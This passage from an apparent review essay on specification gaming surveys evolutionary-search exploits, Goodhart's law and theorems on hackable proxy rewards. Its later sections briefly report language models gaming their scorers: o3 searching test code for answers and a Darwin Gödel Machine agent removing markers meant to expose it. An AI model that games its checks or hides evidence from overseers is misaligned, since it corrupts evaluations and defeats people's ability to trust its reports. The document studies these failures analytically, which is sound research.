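| Narrow conditions | Thompson's tone detector depended on its chip and temperature | He moved, heated and cooled it | Varied conditions in later runs |
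| Narrow conditions | Ofria's organisms stopped copying themselves during the test | Copying speeds rose again | Tracked speeds along each line of descent |
| Narrow conditions | Networks relied on food and poison alternating | High scores from networks with hardly any connections | Random order |
| Unlisted resource | Layzell's circuits apparently amplified radio signals | An oscilloscope showed a weak, wandering output | None reported |
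| Unlisted resource | Sims's twitching swimmers drew energy from errors in how the simulator approximated fast motion | Impossible speeds | A more accurate method of calculation |
| Unlisted resource | Feldt's braking programs overflowed the stored force | Nearly perfect scores almost at once | Not recorded |
| Scorer within reach | H59 added its name to other rules' discoveries | Lenat monitored the rule as it ran | Code that the rules could not modify |
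| Scorer within reach | A GenProg candidate deleted the correct answers | Broken programs suddenly had perfect scores | A new score or a ban on the behaviour |
| Scorer within reach | Agent 114 of the Darwin Gödel Machine removed the markers that exposed it | The archive preserved its code changes | None reported |

A researcher can classify a new case by changing one part of the setup at a time and scoring the candidate again. H59's Worth would have fallen sharply if Eurisko had kept a record of discoverers that no rule could edit. The networks that expected food and poison to alternate fail when the order changes. Layzell's receivers would presumably have lost their signal inside a metal enclosure. Sims's falling tower would keep its score through all these changes, so the fault lies in how the score was defined.

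Some cases fit two rows of the table. Feldt's overflow corrupted the stress readings, so his programs arguably reached the scorer. The table puts the case under unlisted resources because the programs could not alter the scoring code and only gave it a number that it mishandled.

In several of these cases, including Krčah's, Feldt's and Lenat's, researchers investigated because a score seemed too good. An exploit that improved the score by a few percent would have looked like ordinary progress. Other exploits take an expert to spot. Lehman and colleagues describe a search for underground rock layers that would explain the echoes of controlled explosions. The results scored very well by a standard criterion in geology, but an expert who looked at the layouts dismissed them as chaotic piles of polyhedral rocks that nobody with any experience of seismic data could accept.

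Krakovna and colleagues list three challenges: capturing the human concept of a task in a reward, avoiding mistaken assumptions about the domain, and avoiding reward tampering. The table splits the mistaken assumptions into two groups because they need different fixes. More varied trials can reveal that a test is too narrow, but they would not have revealed Feldt's overflow.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) recounts a classification by Pan and colleagues that concerns only the reward. Misweighting gives the right considerations the wrong relative importance. An ontological error is measuring a proxy instead of the right thing, as Sims's experiment did by measuring ground speed instead of walking. A scope error is measuring the right thing over too small an area or too short a time, as the corridor manager did by putting one sensor under one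 lamp. These distinctions are useful for repairing a formula, but H59 and the radio receiver don't clearly fit any of them.

### Why more search makes loopholes likelier

Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is an exploit that outscores every candidate that isn't an exploit. A search that draws n candidates independently and keeps the highest-scoring one will return an exploit whenever it draws one. The chance of that is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

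| Candidates drawn | Chance that the winner is an exploit |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 693 | 50.0% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

The formula does not depend on the quality of the candidates that don't use an exploit. A larger sample will usually contain better ones, but none of them can win if an exploit is also present. An engineer who compares ten designs at a time could use a flawed score for years without trouble, then run into the flaw on the first day that a computer tests 5,000. Rarer exploits take more draws to find. Thompson's run tested about 250,000 circuits, and that many independent draws would have a 22% chance of finding a one-in-a-million exploit.

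Evolution makes new candidates by altering old ones that scored well, which can make a rare exploit far easier to find than it would be by independent random draws. Suppose an exploit requires 20 particular binary digits of a genotype to have the right values. Independent draws find it once in 1,048,576 tries on average. Now suppose each correct digit adds a point to the score, and a search repeatedly flips one of the 20 digits at random, keeping the change only if the score rises. If the search starts from a random genotype with about ten of the digits right, it needs about 59 further trials on average.

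The advantage disappears if the score stays flat until all 20 digits are right. The score in Layzell's oscillator experiments was flat in this way until he also rewarded noise. The search could then improve in small steps towards an oscillator, but the same steps apparently led some runs to a receiver.

Search is also more likely to find a solution that occupies more of the search space. Lehman and colleagues describe two-wheeled robots that Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved to drive towards a light. The textbook design steers gently left and right, which requires a delicate balance between the wheels. Many of the evolved robots spun their way to the light instead, because a very large part of the space of genotypes produces spinning. In this case the common solution also coped better with high speeds and with differences between robots, and it got stuck in corners less often.

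Runs with the same score and the same number of trials can also turn out differently by chance. In an experiment by Richard Lenski and colleagues with Avida, the system Ofria used, about half the populations evolved a program to test whether two numbers were equal. Each did it differently, using 17 to 43 instructions, and in two cases the route included a mutation that halved fitness. An exploit at the end of such a route might appear in one run and not in the next. The figure of 99.3% is therefore a poor forecast for any real run of evolution. Longer runs still give exploits more chances to appear, and selection spreads any that do.

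### Goodhart's law

Economists met a similar problem in monetary policy. In 1975 Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity is likely to break down once people use it as a means of control (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). The familiar version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the rewording and Marilyn Strathern with making it popular.

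In an ordinary building, people switch all the corridor lamps on together, so a light reading under the third lamp is a fair guide to whether the corridor is lit. That regularity no longer holds when a search sets each lamp separately to raise the score, because the search can light the third lamp alone.

*Embedded Agency* summarises four mechanisms that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished in 2018. In regressional Goodhart, the measure correlates imperfectly with the goal, so the candidate with the highest measurement is usually not the best. A basketball team that drafts on height alone, for example, is unlikely to get the best players. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes candidates outside the range where the correlation held. For example, Sims's simulator worked well for ordinary movements but failed for the rapid twitching that selection produced.

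Causal Goodhart occurs when the measure correlates with the goal without causing it, so raising the measure does not advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it informative. The CoastRunners boat is another example. Players who race around the course hit many targets on the way, but hitting targets does not move a boat around the course.

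In adversarial Goodhart, the policy actively manipulates the measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not expect this in its own experiments because the models were not powerful enough. But power may be the wrong criterion, since a GenProg candidate produced by random edits to ordinary code deleted its scorer's answer files. Whether that counts as adversarial depends on whether manipulation requires a plan.

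### When a stand-in can never mislead

Goodhart's law is a warning about what tends to happen, while Skalse and colleagues asked when a proxy reward is unhackable, meaning that it can never mislead. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point, but the reward gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen.

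A reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom, but not the kitchen, is safe if the robot either cleans a room or leaves it alone. Any change that raises this reward gains the owner at least one point from those two rooms, and she can lose at most the one point the kitchen is worth. A reward for the attic alone would not be safe, because it would be higher for a clean attic than for a clean bedroom and kitchen, which together are worth more to her.

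A reward that was safe for predictable robots becomes hackable when the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy tosses a coin, cleaning the attic on heads and doing nothing on tails. On average, it earns half a point of reward and is worth half a point to the owner. Another policy always cleans the kitchen, which earns no reward but is worth a full point to the owner. The first policy earns more reward, even though the owner prefers the second.

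The theorem generalises this. Both rewards can be rescaled so that the worst policy gets 0 and the best gets 10. If the best or worst policies differ between the two rewards, the pair is already hackable. If they are the same, some other policy might get 6 on the true reward and 8 on the proxy. A mixture that starts each run by picking the best policy with 70% probability, and the worst policy otherwise, averages 7 on both rewards. It scores higher than the original policy on the true reward and lower on the proxy.

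To prevent this, every policy must get the same rescaled figure on both rewards, so the two rewards must rank all policies in the same order. The only exception is when one reward gives every policy the same value, and so has no best or worst policy. This version of the argument requires policies that can remember the choice made at the start. Skalse and colleagues reached the same conclusion, with a harder proof, for policies that respond only to the current situation.

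The theorem still holds if one considers only policies close to the best, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. It does not hold for a finite list of policies, such as all the deterministic policies in a finite environment. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any such list, there is a proxy that never misleads and is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a small correction that excludes a degenerate case.

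A genetic algorithm that searches strings of fixed length has a finite list of candidates, so the theorem does not rule out every score it could use. In the corridor, a score of 1 for 010010 and 0 for the other 63 strings would be safe, but writing that score requires already knowing the answer.

The theorem also doesn't imply that a given training run will go wrong. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition counts disagreements in both directions, including a dishwashing robot that somehow solves climate change but scores poorly on the dishes. Pan and colleagues tested deliberately flawed rewards and found hacking in 5 of 9 settings. Looser definitions also allow positive results. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the definition from *Correlated Proxies*, which compares a policy with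 a baseline, and proves, under its assumptions, that its repaired rewards avoid hacking.

### Newer theory, 2025 and 2026

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the theorem from rewards to simulators. In the paper, a simulator is exploitable if it ranks one policy above another while the real world ranks them in the opposite order. Over the set of all policies, every simulator that ranks policies differently from the real world is exploitable, unless either the simulator or the real world gives every policy the same value. Unlike with rewards, restricting the policies to a finite list does not guarantee that a safe, imperfect simulator exists.

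The same paper offers a looser standard, which ignores a disagreement unless the gap between the two policies exceeds a tolerance ε both in the simulator and in reality. Let rewards run from 0 to 1 per step, and let δ be the largest share of probability that the simulator misplaces in any single step. Disagreements then stay within the tolerance if the agent's effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, is no longer than

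H = ½ × [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the safe horizon is 11 steps. A simulator 100 times as accurate extends it to 101. The result quantifies the old intuition that small errors add up when an agent plans far ahead. It would have been of limited use to Sims, however. If neither the simulator nor the world involves chance, a simulator that gets a position wrong by a millimetre assigns all the probability to the wrong state, which makes δ equal to 1 and shrinks the safe horizon to 1 + ε steps. The proofs also assume a finite number of states, whereas positions and speeds vary continuously.

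*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) examines why some flawed scores remain useful under heavy optimisation. It treats each score as the candidate's true value plus an error, and shows that the outcome depends on the tails of the distributions, meaning how often extreme values occur. A bell curve has light tails, so huge values almost never occur, while in a heavy-tailed distribution an occasional value dwarfs all the rest. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak if further optimisation is useless for the true goal, and strong if it does harm.

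Majka and El-Mhamdi add a benign form of Goodhart's law. If the true value and the error are independent, both follow bell curves, and the true value has twice the variance of the error, then about two-thirds of an extreme score comes from the true value. The score is a poor guide to which of the very top candidates is better, but their true value still rises with the score.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a harmful case, in which the error has heavy tails and large errors go with low true values. The true value averages 1 across all candidates but, with one choice of settings, roughly 0.01 among those that score above 10 and 0.0001 among those that score above 100. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a similar progression from useless to harmful as the error's tail grows heavier. The outcome also depends on how the true value is linked to the error. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example,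 that link makes the true value fall faster when the tail is somewhat lighter.

In practice, software bugs may be a source of heavy tails. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolutionary search at the University of Freiburg that played the computer game Q\*bert. It found a sequence of moves after which the level never ended and points kept accumulating. This raised the record from about 24,000 to nearly a million, a forty-fold improvement that ordinary differences in skill rarely produce.

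*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves, under fairly broad conditions, that as a proxy is optimized harder, true performance either keeps moving in one direction or has exactly one turning point. A developer who could measure true performance would therefore know when to stop. Few of the older experimenters could measure it. The method in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* trains a policy against a set of plausible proxies instead of a single one, and does not depend on finding the turning point.

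*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies an idea from the economics of employment contracts, that workers neglect duties nobody measures. In the paper's model, an agent divides limited effort among several qualities, and the scorer measures only some of them. The agent gives weight λ to the score and 1 − λ to the designer's real wishes. When λ is between 0 and 1, the agent never puts more effort into an unmeasured quality than the designer would want, and usually puts in less.

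To see how large the effect might be, suppose a programming agent has 100 units of effort to divide between passing tests, which the scorer measures, and writing readable code, which it doesn't. The designer values both equally, and the quality of each equals the square root of the effort spent on it, so the ideal split is 50–50.

| Weight on the score (λ) | Effort on tests | Effort on readability | Loss of total value |
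|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 99 | 1 | 23% |

Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". In the example, the distortion is certain but may be small, which suggests a milder reading. The model also assumes that the scorer always misses something. For a narrow task, the scorer may miss nothing important, as with a test that checks both the order and the contents of a sorted list.

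Wang and Huang's warning about tools is more persuasive. If each tool and each pair of tools must be checked, 10 tools require 55 checks and 20 require 210. Testing budgets rarely grow that fast. Wang and Huang also conjecture that agents above some threshold of ability switch from gaming the scorer to degrading it. The GenProg candidate that deleted files is evidence against treating ability as the main requirement for degrading a scorer, because it needed only permission to write to the disk.

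### What, if anything, has a goal

One ordinary test of whether something pursues a goal is to block its route and see whether it finds another. The selection process in Ofria's experiment passes this test. When he varied the test inputs, the population evolved organisms that performed the speed-boosting tasks only part of the time. The old kind died out and a different kind multiplied, but no individual organism tried a new approach.

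Even selection optimises a score only approximately, because it favours whatever leaves copies, and a high score is usually the best way to do that. Lehman and colleagues describe how evolved programs fill up with junk code, which drastically slows the search. The junk does not raise a program's score, but it makes random changes less likely to hit something important, so the program's offspring more often survive intact. In another experiment, the mutation rate could itself evolve, and it fell to zero, which prevented any further improvement.

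Neither Layzell's receiver nor the tone detector pursued a goal. If somebody had switched off the computers whose signals the receiver apparently amplified, its output signal would have stopped, and the circuit would not have searched for another source. The tone detector's output settled at one voltage or the other because of the way its parts were connected.

H59 checked for valuable conjectures and wrote its own name in the list of discoverers. This only looks self-serving, since nothing in the published accounts suggests that H59 represented its own Worth. If Lenat had moved the list to a new slot, H59 would presumably have stopped gaining points until another chance edit produced a rule that wrote to the new slot.

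An agent that plans can differ from the other systems by representing how it is scored, predicting which actions will pass, and changing course within a single run if one fails. OpenAI's o3 wrote a program that searched the running test code for the correct answer, which is hard to explain unless the model had some representation of how the scoring worked.

### Is "cheating" the right word?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a reason to use words such as "want" and "try" fairly freely. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he argued that people can often predict a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A person who knows nothing about a chess computer's program, for example, still expects it to protect its queen. On Dennett's view, if this strategy predicts a system's behaviour reliably, there is no deeper fact about whether the system really has beliefs and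 desires.

The stance works well for a population under selection. Somebody who thought of Ofria's organisms as trying to evade the test would have expected trouble after his first repair. Lehman and colleagues similarly advise experimenters to adopt an "adversarial mindset" and look for design choices an agent could exploit. Wang and Huang take a related position from economics, in which an agent need not literally maximise anything as long as its choices are consistent enough to fit the model. They would estimate λ by comparing an agent's behaviour with and without evaluation.

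*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, uses a stricter definition of an optimiser. A system qualifies only if it searches internally through possibilities for those that do well by an objective it represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, and somebody may have optimised its shape, but it isn't an optimiser because it doesn't search. The paper calls evolution or training the base optimiser. If the base optimiser produces a system that is itself an optimiser, that system is a mesa-optimiser, and its internal objective may differ from the score that shaped it.

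Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser depends on what happens inside a system, whereas Dennett's approach relies on patterns in its behaviour. Under the first definition, the tone detector, the receiver and H59 are like bottle caps, which are shaped by optimisation but do not search for solutions themselves. A planning language model might be a mesa-optimiser, but its behaviour alone cannot settle the matter, because a large collection of learned habits could produce similar actions. The difference between habits and search matters in practice because a habit may fail when the scorer changes, whereas a system that searches can work out a new route by itself.

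The objection to the word "cheating" is that a cheat normally knows a rule and breaks it to gain an advantage, whereas H59 had no information about any rule against claiming credit. The word also draws attention to the candidate's character, when it is more useful to ask what the score rewarded. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) takes a similar view in summarising earlier theory, calling the gap between proxy and aim "a property of the proxy, not the optimizer's intent". Lehman and colleagues write that evolution had "discovered another cheat", although they deny that it has foresight.

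Calling these behaviours "cheating" does little harm as shorthand, provided that a description of the mechanism follows. The word is more apt for language models. The Darwin Gödel Machine's model was explicitly told to leave the markers alone, and o3 acknowledged when asked that users would not want its behaviour. In Anthropic's experiment, telling a model that exploits were acceptable reduced its other misconduct, although it kept using the exploits. A note in Eurisko's files allowing rules to claim any credit they liked would not have affected H59. It seems reasonable to reserve "cheating" for systems that can take the rule into account, while leaving open what they experience or intend.

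### The same freedom produces good designs

Krakovna and colleagues give a reason not to treat these results as misbehaviour. They argue that a researcher who is developing learning algorithms should welcome a loophole, because it shows that the algorithm can find new ways to reach a stated objective. In their view, the same ingenuity produced AlphaGo's Move 37 and the robot arm that turned its brick upside down.

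Several of Lehman and colleagues' stories support this. Antoine Cully and colleagues evolved gaits that could keep a six-legged robot walking after damage. Their program looked for the fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground, including never for all six. The researchers thought that case was impossible, but the program found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. In another project, researchers disabled a robot's gripper so that it could not open, and the search found a way to strike a box that forced the fingers apart and left the box held firmly between them. That defeated the purpose of the experiment, but it would be useful in a robot with a broken gripper.

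Peter Bentley evolved tables after professional designers told him that a computer could not invent one. He scored each design on whether its top was flat, whether it stayed upright under a load and whether it was light enough to carry. The results included a four-legged table and one with a small, heavy base, and one of the designs was built and used for nearly two decades. Christian Gagné and colleagues evolved a system of lenses that performed twice as well as two earlier designs thought likely to be optimal, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Bentley's search was just as free to produce something absurd, but his score included portability, while the specification for the lenses evidently set no sensible limit on thickness.

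Restrictions can rule out good unexpected solutions along with bad ones. Bird and Layzell acknowledge that constraining evolution makes circuits easier to understand, but warn that it also gives up the possible advantages of unconventional design. Skalse and colleagues nevertheless recommend limiting either the available policies or the amount of optimisation.

Whether a restriction rules out legitimate solutions depends on what it forbids. A ban on feedback loops would have excluded Thompson's circuit, and a ban on body parts other than feet touching the ground would have excluded the elbow-walker. Preventing a repair program from deleting the correct answers excludes no legitimate solution, and neither does preventing a kernel from replacing the timer, since a faster kernel never needs to do that.
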